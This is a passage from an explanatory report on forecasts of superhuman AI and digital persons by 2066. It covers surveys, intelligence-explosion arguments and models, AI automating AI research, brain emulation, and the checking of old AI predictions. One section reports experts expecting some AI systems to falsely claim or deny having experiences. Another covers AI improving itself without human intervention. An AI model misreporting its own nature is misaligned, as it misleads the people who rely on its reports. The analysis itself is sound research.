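| The same surveys | Full automation of labour | Below 50%; about 25% in the 2023 round, if the curve rose in a straight line |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in non-physical work | About 60% |
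| Metaculus, 2025 | AGI, under the site's rules | Above 50% |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | At least 75% |

The Cybernews poll is omitted because its percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. LEAP's figure is the most useful starting point for the claim about digital persons because its definition of AGI excludes physical work and compares AI with strong professionals, and because it includes an explicit probability that AGI won't arrive this century. For the version of the claim that allows 300 years, LEAP implies at least an 80% chance of AGI. Its experts gave no dates beyond 2100, so the remaining 20% could mean AGI in 2110, AGI in 2900 or no AGI at all.

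## Forecasts of the step from human-level to far greater ability

LEAP's definition of AGI requires it to beat the 90th-percentile professional, while the 2066 claim requires software that beats the best experts in almost every field. Progress from the first level to the second might take months or many decades, so we need a separate probability that superhuman ability arrives by the end of 2066, given that human-level AI arrives before then. That probability depends heavily on how many years are left at that point.

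### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a short wait between human-level and far greater ability. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve. If each one needed 50 years to design a successor 1% better than itself, there would be steady improvement but no explosion.

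The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
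2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (within decades).

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. Chalmers chose cautious time scales, but thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

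Even the cautious time scales fit well within 300 years, but two steps that each take several decades could easily run past 2066. But the 2066 claim requires only a system that outperforms the best experts in almost every field, which is roughly AI+ rather than AI++, so it depends mainly on the first two premises.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that engineers could still build a machine that uses whatever physical process the brain uses. John Searle objected that a simulation might lack real understanding,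 but his objection doesn't affect a claim about what the software can do.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, as with the emulated accountant. Emulation might still help indirectly, because many emulated researchers running at high speed could look for a better method. Machine learning is easier to extend, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

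The premise that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than humans is probably the safest of Chalmers's three. It could be false if humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, or if our ability to build minds stops at our own level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit. Software already far exceeds people at chess and some other narrow tasks, which makes a general ceiling at the human level even harder to believe.

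The third relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence reaches 100 times the starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that concern intelligence itself.

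### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that its intelligence will then grow quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence because very few things grow that fast for that long.

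Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for proportionality thin. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right that one example can't support a rule covering dozens of generations of machines.

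His strongest evidence is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Keeping computer chips improving at the same rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because later discoveries in a subject are harder regardless of who studies it.

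The chip example also supports the opposing view. Chips kept improving at a similar rate throughout those decades because companies spent far more on research. If better AI can supply the extra research, progress could continue or speed up even as ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

Another problem is that some steps, such as building chip factories and power stations or running large experiments, take time. If AI greatly speeds up nine-tenths of the work but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so these steps might keep getting faster too. Even a tenfold speed-up would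 fit a decade of research into a year, so bottlenecks are a weak objection to a forecast with 40 years to run.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that a rapid trend will continue. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. The population grew extremely fast for some time, but then growth slowed. Chalmers accepts that physics must eventually limit machine intelligence too, but sees no reason to think that human brains are close to the limit.

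Finally, some philosophers doubt that intelligence is one quantity that can keep growing. Thorstad credits this objection to others and raises a related problem about measurement. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

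Chalmers had tried to avoid the problem by restating his argument without the concept of intelligence. The new version needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. This answers the philosophical doubt but leaves it uncertain which abilities would improve. AI could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at settling a family dispute or running a school, and such a system would not meet the 2066 claim.

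Thorstad's objections are most convincing against AI++. He grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If human-level AI already beats most professionals, beating the best ones may be a step of that size.

### A model of the feedback loop

In a simple model, AI does all the research needed to improve AI, and the number of computers stays the same. Each doubling of AI's ability raises research output, but the next doubling also requires more research, because the easiest ideas have already been found. The next doubling takes less time than the last if output rises by a larger factor than the research required, and more time if it rises by a smaller factor.

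Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and every doubling also doubles research output. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months. If each requires 2.5 times as much, the second takes 12 × 2.5/2 = 15 months.

| | Research needed rises 1.5 times per doubling | Research needed rises 2.5 times per doubling |
|---|---|---|
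| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 9 months | 15 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.8 months | 29 months |
| 10th doubling | 0.9 months | 89 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 45 months | 399 months (33 years) |

Ability grows 1,024-fold in both cases, either in less than four years or over a third of a century. If the loop began in 2030, even the slow version would complete its ten doublings before 2066. A forecaster can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still accept the 2066 claim, as long as human-level AI arrives early enough.

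Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation for this process:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is AI's ability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *r* is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is more than 1, the doublings become so short that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the faster case in the table, for example, an endless series of doublings would take only 48 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects ability to literally become infinite. Something would interrupt the growth first, but perhaps only after an enormous increase in ability.

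He derives *r* from a standard economic model of research as 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when there are more researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The value of λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. In the table's example, λ is 1, which makes *r* about 1.4 in the faster case and 0.7 in the slower one.

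Ord adds that each trip around the loop takes time, because an AI system must design, test and train its successor before the successor can begin work. If this time has a fixed minimum, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements become, but progress could still be extremely fast. If no doubling in the table could take less than three months, ten doublings in the faster case would take 52 months instead of 45.

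A more important limitation for forecasts of superhuman persons is that, in much of the recent work, *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computers. Doubling it provides twice as many researchers of the same ability, but does not make any of them superhuman. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and considers it a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

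### What researchers have forecast

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. The answers are mainly of historical interest because the survey is old and many of the respondents were AGI-conference attendees.

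The AI Impacts surveys put similar questions to a much broader group. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that HLMI already existed and to estimate what would follow. The median answers were:

| | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

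The 2016 medians were the same, except that the 60% figure was 50%, so these answers hardly changed while the forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier.

Survey respondents also judged the argument that Good's feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Most researchers therefore took an intelligence explosion seriously, but the typical respondent did not expect AI to become vastly superior within two years.

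These answers give a rough probability for 2066. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2047, the 50% date in the 2023 survey, leaving 19 years. If the probability of vastly superior AI then rises in a straight line from 10% after two years to 60% after 30, it reaches about 40% by 2066. The figure for the 2066 claim should be higher, because the claim doesn't require AI to be vastly better than people at every profession, including physical ones, and an earlier arrival of HLMI would raise it further by leaving more time.

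### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that gains in research productivity from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

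The most direct evidence concerns diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, used past progress in three areas of AI research to estimate that the "returns to research effort" are between 1.2 and 1.9. This quantity is also called *r*, and although it may not be on the same scale as Ord's, progress again accelerates if it is above 1. If AI did all AI research, *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

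Those conditions are demanding, and the estimates are very uncertain. The estimates also cover a period when computing power and the number of researchers grew together, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, but nobody knows whether they will continue to be enough. Training time could also slow progress, since one run can take three months or more.

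Even if software alone cannot sustain the loop, AI might speed up the design and manufacture of chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper posted on the AI Alignment Forum, treats chip design and chip manufacture as separate feedback loops. These would be slower than the software loop because factories take years to build. The delay matters a great deal to a forecast for 2028, but much less to one for 2066.

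AI companies have also published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic says AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This figure doesn't measure how fast AI improves. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

If METR is right that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, either AI is also speeding up some of the work that people still lead, or something other than AI is contributing. Either way, a very good new tool might produce a single doubling. The sign of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that kept rising without additional staff or computers.

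Pachocki expects AI to be able to improve itself without human intervention before long, and he expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Chalmers thought this kind of decision not to go ahead was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. His argument sets such decisions aside, but the 2066 claim does not, so a forecaster has to lower the claim's probability to allow for them. A pause of a few years would make little difference by 2066, but a ban lasting decades could make the claim false even if all of Chalmers's premises are true.

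## Forecasts of digital minds and brain emulations

A machine that beat every expert would satisfy the 2066 claim only if it also had a lasting character, a memory of its own past and aims that it pursued for months. Forecasts of this "person" part are much rarer than forecasts of AGI. Most of them also cover whether the machine will have experiences, which is not part of the claim.

### The survey of 67 experts

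In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people a long list of questions about digital minds. Because few researchers specialise in the subject, Caviola and Saad recruited widely through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI policy organisations and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. The participants included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

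Caviola and Saad's questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), first checked that participants understood its definition of a digital mind, which requires experiences and a roughly human capacity for welfare. Under this definition, an emulation that can experience what a human experiences is a digital mind, but an AI does not qualify merely because it can do virtually all economically useful work.

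| Digital minds... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| are possible in principle | 90% | 86% |
| will exist at some point | 73% | 71% |
| will exist by 2025 | 4.5% | 8% |
| will exist by 2030 | 20% | 26% |
| will exist by 2040 | 40% | 40% |
| will exist by 2050 | 50% | 49% |
| will exist by 2100 | 65% | 63% |

A straight line between the medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 55% chance of a digital mind by 2066. The typical participant put only about 8 percentage points on the first one arriving after 2100, and 27 on there never being one. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that stops anyone from building digital minds. Others thought governments might regulate the technology or people might decide against it for ethical reasons.

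The median for 2040 varied by group. It was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to give a reliable figure, but they have the most practice at assigning probabilities, and unlike the digital minds researchers, they did not choose their career because they found the subject important.

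Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. One result is consistent with this. When asked to guess their own group's median answer for 2040, the AI specialists guessed 32% on average, which was 18 points too low. The specialists may have been thinking of sceptical colleagues who never took the survey. Or people in the field may keep their more startling expectations to themselves, so everyone underestimates how common they are.

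Most participants expected AGI to come before digital minds. The median probability of the reverse order was 27.5%, with one cluster of answers near zero and another around 50%. These answers allow for the possibility that digital minds never exist. Dividing 27.5% by the 73% chance that they will exist gives about a 38% probability that they come first if they ever exist, so the order is less certain than the median alone suggests. Participants who expected AGI first pointed out that companies have stronger reasons to build it, and that AGI would make digital minds easier to create. A few others argued that digital minds could come first because having a mind may take less intelligence than AGI does.

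Many participants thought of digital minds as following AGI, so their 55% for 2066 already includes their doubts about AGI. Multiplying it by LEAP's 60% for AGI would count much of that doubt twice.

### What AI researchers and the public expect

In a larger survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) questioned people with less of a stake in the subject. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 American adults. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. They set no minimum for welfare, so a system with faint or simple experiences would qualify.

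Like AI Impacts, Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for dates and others for probabilities. Among those who named dates, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups surveyed, the same as in Caviola and Saad's survey. This version of the question did not let anyone answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues caution may have made the dates too early. The other respondents could enter a low probability for every date. A straight line through the researchers' medians for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2071, 21 years later. However, when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two versions, so the 21-year gap may not reflect a real difference.

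| | Caviola and Saad's experts | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early date | 20% by 2030 | 25% by 2034 | 30% by 2034 |
| By 2066 (straight line) | about 55% | about 47% | about 45% |
| By 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 27% | 10% | 25% |

The researchers' median probability for "never" was 10%, but their mean was 29%, so a minority must have been close to certain that no AI will ever have experiences.

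The similarity of the three columns suggests that everyone is relying on much the same intuitions, and perhaps on much the same news, so the columns may not be three separate pieces of evidence. AI researchers know how the systems work, but that knowledge doesn't tell them which physical processes produce experience. If it did, their answers would probably differ more from those of people who have never trained a model.

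### Why these forecasts may never be settled

The first forecast date in Caviola and Saad's survey, the end of 2025, has passed, but nobody can say for certain whether a digital mind existed by then. The median answer of 4.5% would receive a Brier score of 0.002 if none did and 0.912 if one did. At least one participant argued that digital minds might already exist. The questionnaire included a warning that its questions had "less precise resolution criteria" than those of other forecasting surveys.

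Asking an AI system whether it has experiences doesn't help establish whether it does. A language model learns from what people have written about their feelings, so it can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Developers can also train it to deny having experiences. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected a minority of AI systems to falsely claim experiences and a minority of digital minds to falsely deny them.

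In both of Dreksler and colleagues' samples, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that we could tell if an AI had subjective experience, which leaves a 40% chance that we couldn't. Respondents thought AI researchers, neuroscientists, psychologists and ethicists should help judge whether an AI has it, but experts in these fields don't agree on what experience is or how to detect it.

The standards for judging a system conscious can also shift over time. One of Caviola and Saad's participants suggested that people would have judged today's systems conscious if they had suddenly appeared five or ten years ago. Because the systems improved gradually, people got used to each step and decided that consciousness must need something more. If this keeps happening, people will keep moving the date of the first digital mind later, regardless of what is built.

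A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by predicting opinion. Caviola and Saad also asked what proportion of citizens will believe in digital minds ten years after the first one exists. A pollster could measure that belief, but wouldn't know when to start counting the ten years. A question with a calendar date would work better, such as whether most consciousness researchers will say in 2066 that some AI system has experiences. The answer would show what researchers believe, though they could be wrong.

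### Counting systems by their outward traits

Shiller's five traits, which include lasting goals and a stable personality, are much easier to check. He uses them to estimate how many person-like systems there will be, first from demand and then from the supply of computing power.

To estimate demand, he considers possible uses one at a time, including virtual friends, tutors, assistants, employees, robot pets and game characters. For each use, he sets ranges for when a viable product will appear, how many people might want it, how quickly they will adopt it, and what fraction of the products will be person-like enough to count. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and records the results.

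Shiller gives a 50% chance that no viable robot pet ever appears, and otherwise expects one between about 2028 and 2032. The potential customers are 5% to 25% of the world's pet owners. Between 0.25% and 2% of them buy a robot at launch, the share eventually levels off at 10% to 30%, and each buyer has 1.2 robots on average. If there are a billion pet owners and the other values are near the middle of their ranges, there are 150 million potential customers, of whom 1.5 million buy 1.8 million robots at launch. At saturation, 30 million customers own 36 million robots. In half of the simulation's runs, no product appears and the number of robots is zero.

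Shiller's medians for all the uses add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The means are far higher, at 265 million and 12 billion, because a few uses are unlikely to succeed but would produce enormous numbers if they did.

Adding medians can badly understate a total. Suppose ten products each have an independent 40% chance of selling a million units and a 60% chance of selling none. Every median is zero, so their sum is zero, but the chance that at least one product sells is over 99%. Adding the upper limits can badly overstate the total, because it assumes that every product does extremely well at once. Shiller acknowledges that adding up the categories has limitations, since success in one market could help or hurt another.

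The supply estimate multiplies the world's AI computing power by the share that runs digital minds, then divides by the power each mind needs. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, the world's AI chips can perform 3.25 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second. If 0.1% of that goes to digital minds, 3.25 × 10²² operations per second are available. If each mind needs as much computing as a human brain, which he puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 32 million could run at once. If each needs only as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model, uses to produce 100 word fragments a second (1.4 × 10¹² operations per second), 23 billion could run at once.

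| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, medians added | 4.8 million | 1.3 billion |
| Demand, means added | 265 million | 12 billion |
| Demand, upper limits added | 2.3 billion | 91 billion |
| Supply, moderate scenario, 0.01% to 0.1% of computing | 60,000 to 400 million | 3 million to 20 billion |

Shiller's full set of supply scenarios for 2050 runs from about a thousand minds to more than 200 trillion, so the middle range depends on a judgement about which assumptions are reasonable. The supply figures count minds running at the same moment, while the demand figures count individuals who may be idle most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, in which case the computing power needed to run one mind continuously could support 28 friends. He therefore thinks that a shortage of chips is unlikely to limit the numbers and that demand matters more.

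If these estimates are even roughly right, software with a steady personality and a memory will be common decades before 2066. Such software need not be very intelligent, and the estimates provide little evidence about whether it would have experiences. The "person" part of the claim would then look much easier to satisfy than the "superhuman" part, provided that one system can be both.

### Copying a brain

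Whole brain emulation copies an existing personality, so nobody has to design one. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described three tasks: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a working model, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they gave emulation about a 50% chance by 2064, with the date depending heavily on which features of neurons turn out to matter, which is still uncertain.

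*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal processes, from a simulation, which may only reproduce its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style convincingly, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary would probably be made up. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

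To build a brain emulation, researchers would first record how neurons behave in a living brain, because wiring alone doesn't reveal how each cell responds to its inputs. After the subject's death, they would preserve the brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. A computer model would then combine the wiring with the recorded activity, and the researchers would connect the model to a real or simulated body to see whether it behaves like the original.

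So far, researchers have complete wiring maps for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. They have also scanned several whole brains of larval zebrafish and are still correcting the traced neurons. According to a summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so this piece contains less than 0.2% of them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

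Cost is the simplest measure of how far we are from mapping a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At $1, a human map would cost $86 billion, which is within the $100 billion it marks as a possible budget.

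The projection looks optimistic for mammals, whose neurons are larger and harder to trace. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron in total. Even if AI did the proofreading for free, imaging would still cost $3–4 per neuron, so reaching $1 would also require much cheaper imaging. The plan also needed 20 microscopes running for five years. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need nearly 25,000 microscopes for the same time.

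Simulating large brain models is further along than mapping real brains. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation, describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion connections and 86 brain regions. The largest complete wiring map covers only 120,000 neurons, so the simulation can't reproduce the full wiring of any particular mouse's cortex. It can show how damage spreads through a cortex, but it doesn't contain any individual animal's memories. Other teams have run models close to the size of a human brain, but with much simpler neurons.

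Getting the data to make a model faithful is the harder problem. No one has yet recorded every individual signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with only about 300 neurons. Neuroscientists also don't know whether an emulation must include the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, or the brain's many cells that aren't neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so a large increase in funding could speed up progress considerably.

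The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", which could mean before or after 2066. One of the institute's scientists helped to write the 2025 review, so the two sources are not independent. A forecaster can do better by splitting the problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides it into two largely separate challenges, scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working emulation. If each has a 60% chance of success by 2066 and they are independent, the chance of both is 36%.

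### Which route experts expect first

Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median estimate of 88%, against 70% for machine learning systems such as language models. But they thought machine learning was most likely to produce the first digital mind, with a median of 50%, against 15% for brain simulation, 10% for other designs such as brain-like chips, and 20% for no digital mind ever. These figures are medians, so they need not add up to 100%.

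Their main reasons were that companies already spend heavily on machine learning and that the large brain simulation projects have a poor record. One participant mentioned the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of its ambitious goals. Several participants expected emulation only in the distant future or after AGI, when AI could help with the scanning and modelling.

Emulation therefore adds only a little probability to the 2066 claim, especially since a faithful copy of an ordinary person would have ordinary abilities. It matters more over 300 years, because machine learning could stall for reasons unrelated to brain scanning, and emulation would then offer another way to create a digital person.

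### Whether capable AI will be person-like

If machine learning is the likelier route, its products may be highly intelligent without resembling people. Shiller sees no obvious reason for AI to think the way we do. Companies might automate most office work with specialised tools that design a product, write its code and test it, none of which has a personality. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, pursued goals skilfully without seeming to have a personality. Companies may even prefer such machines, because a workforce of likeable artificial people who can't leave would look too much like slavery.

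He gives a virtual friend 87% for mindedness but a virtual employee or researcher only 36%, with low marks for personality and lasting goals. By his estimates, the systems most likely to become superhuman are therefore among the least person-like, and the best companions may not need to be especially clever. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar view among AI researchers. They asked about a range of human-level tasks, including working as a therapist or a judge, and no majority thought subjective experience was necessary for any of them.

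Customers may want a person even when the work doesn't require one. Millions of people already use companion chatbots, according to the companies that run them. If users prefer someone who remembers them, companies can give an assistant or tutor a distinctive character, and users may be slower to switch to a competitor. Training on human writing also tends to produce human-like behaviour without anyone planning it. Shiller adds that people who dislike person-like AI at first may change their minds as it gradually enters their lives.

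Caviola and Saad asked experts to assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system built by 2040, and to estimate what share of digital minds ten years later would exist to talk with people in a human-like way. The median estimate was 10%, but about a third of participants expected more than half.

Even the lower figure would be enough for the 2066 claim, which needs only one qualifying system and so could be true even if most AI consists of impersonal tools. The claim depends more on whether the best AI of the 2060s is a single general model or a collection of specialised ones. Giving a general model a lasting character and memory might be a fairly small product decision, and with so many developers, someone would probably make it. In a collection of specialised tools, the nearest thing to a person might be the agent that supervises them, and the expert panel would have to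 decide whether the agent and its tools count as one system.

A ban could prevent even that single case. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of AI researchers, and 31% of the public supported an outright government ban. Those questions were about subjective experience, so support for a law against human-like personalities might be higher or lower. For a ban alone to keep the claim false, it would have to hold in every country able to build such a system, from the time the technology exists until 2066.

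## Checking the early predictions against their sources

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. That record should help in judging a forecast for 2066. But the best-known predictions often circulate in shortened or misdated versions, and one of the most famous is attributed to someone who denied making it.

### How to score an old prediction

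The scorer first finds the original text and reads the passage around the famous sentence. She then writes down what had to happen, and by when, before checking what did happen. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend judging the most reasonable falsifiable version of the claim. They also advise ignoring what forecasters later say they meant, because people tend to remember their own predictions as better than they were.

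*Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, is a good test case. Simon delivered it as a speech on 14 November 1957, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that in the same period most theories in psychology would come to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs. Conversable Economist's version ends at "qualitative statements", which makes the psychology prediction almost trivial, since psychologists had always written those.

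The ten years ended in November 1967. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, mistakenly gives 1968 because it counts from publication. No computer was close to the chess title in either year. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late. The predictions about theorems and psychology also failed, but whether the one about music failed depends on which critics we ask. Simon also said that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future", but he gave no date, so nobody can score that prediction.

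The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once in his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for forecasters, which was never to make negative predictions. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That verdict is hard to defend for forecasts with a ten-year deadline. However, the chess prediction did come true late, and a scorer should distinguish late predictions from impossible ones, because a forecast for 2066 that came true 30 years late would still come true well before 2326.

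### Turing's forecasts

Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play the imitation game, his name for the test, well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. A machine could meet that standard by fooling three interrogators in ten. Popular accounts say that Turing expected a machine to pass the test by 2000, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his figures belong to a separate prediction and are not the pass mark for the test.

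No machine had clearly fulfilled Turing's prediction by 2000. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games in a public online test, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and 66% for real people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late, and with much larger machines. Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 56%, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one bit each it would need about 400 times the storage he specified.

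Turing also expected that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction was wrong in 2000, and people still argue about whether machines can think.

Turing was much more cautious about a harder version of the game. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that in a 1952 radio broadcast he gave it "at least 100 years" before a machine would stand any chance with no questions barred. This forecast can't be confirmed until 2052, but an earlier success would refute it. Five-minute games don't settle the matter. When Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the language model for a person, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the models' earlier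 successes all came in English, with American participants and elaborate prompts written by researchers.

### Simon and "any work that a man can do"

In a 1960 chapter about whether machines would manage corporations, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Quoted alone, this looks like a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates the sentence to 1965, which moves the deadline to 1985.

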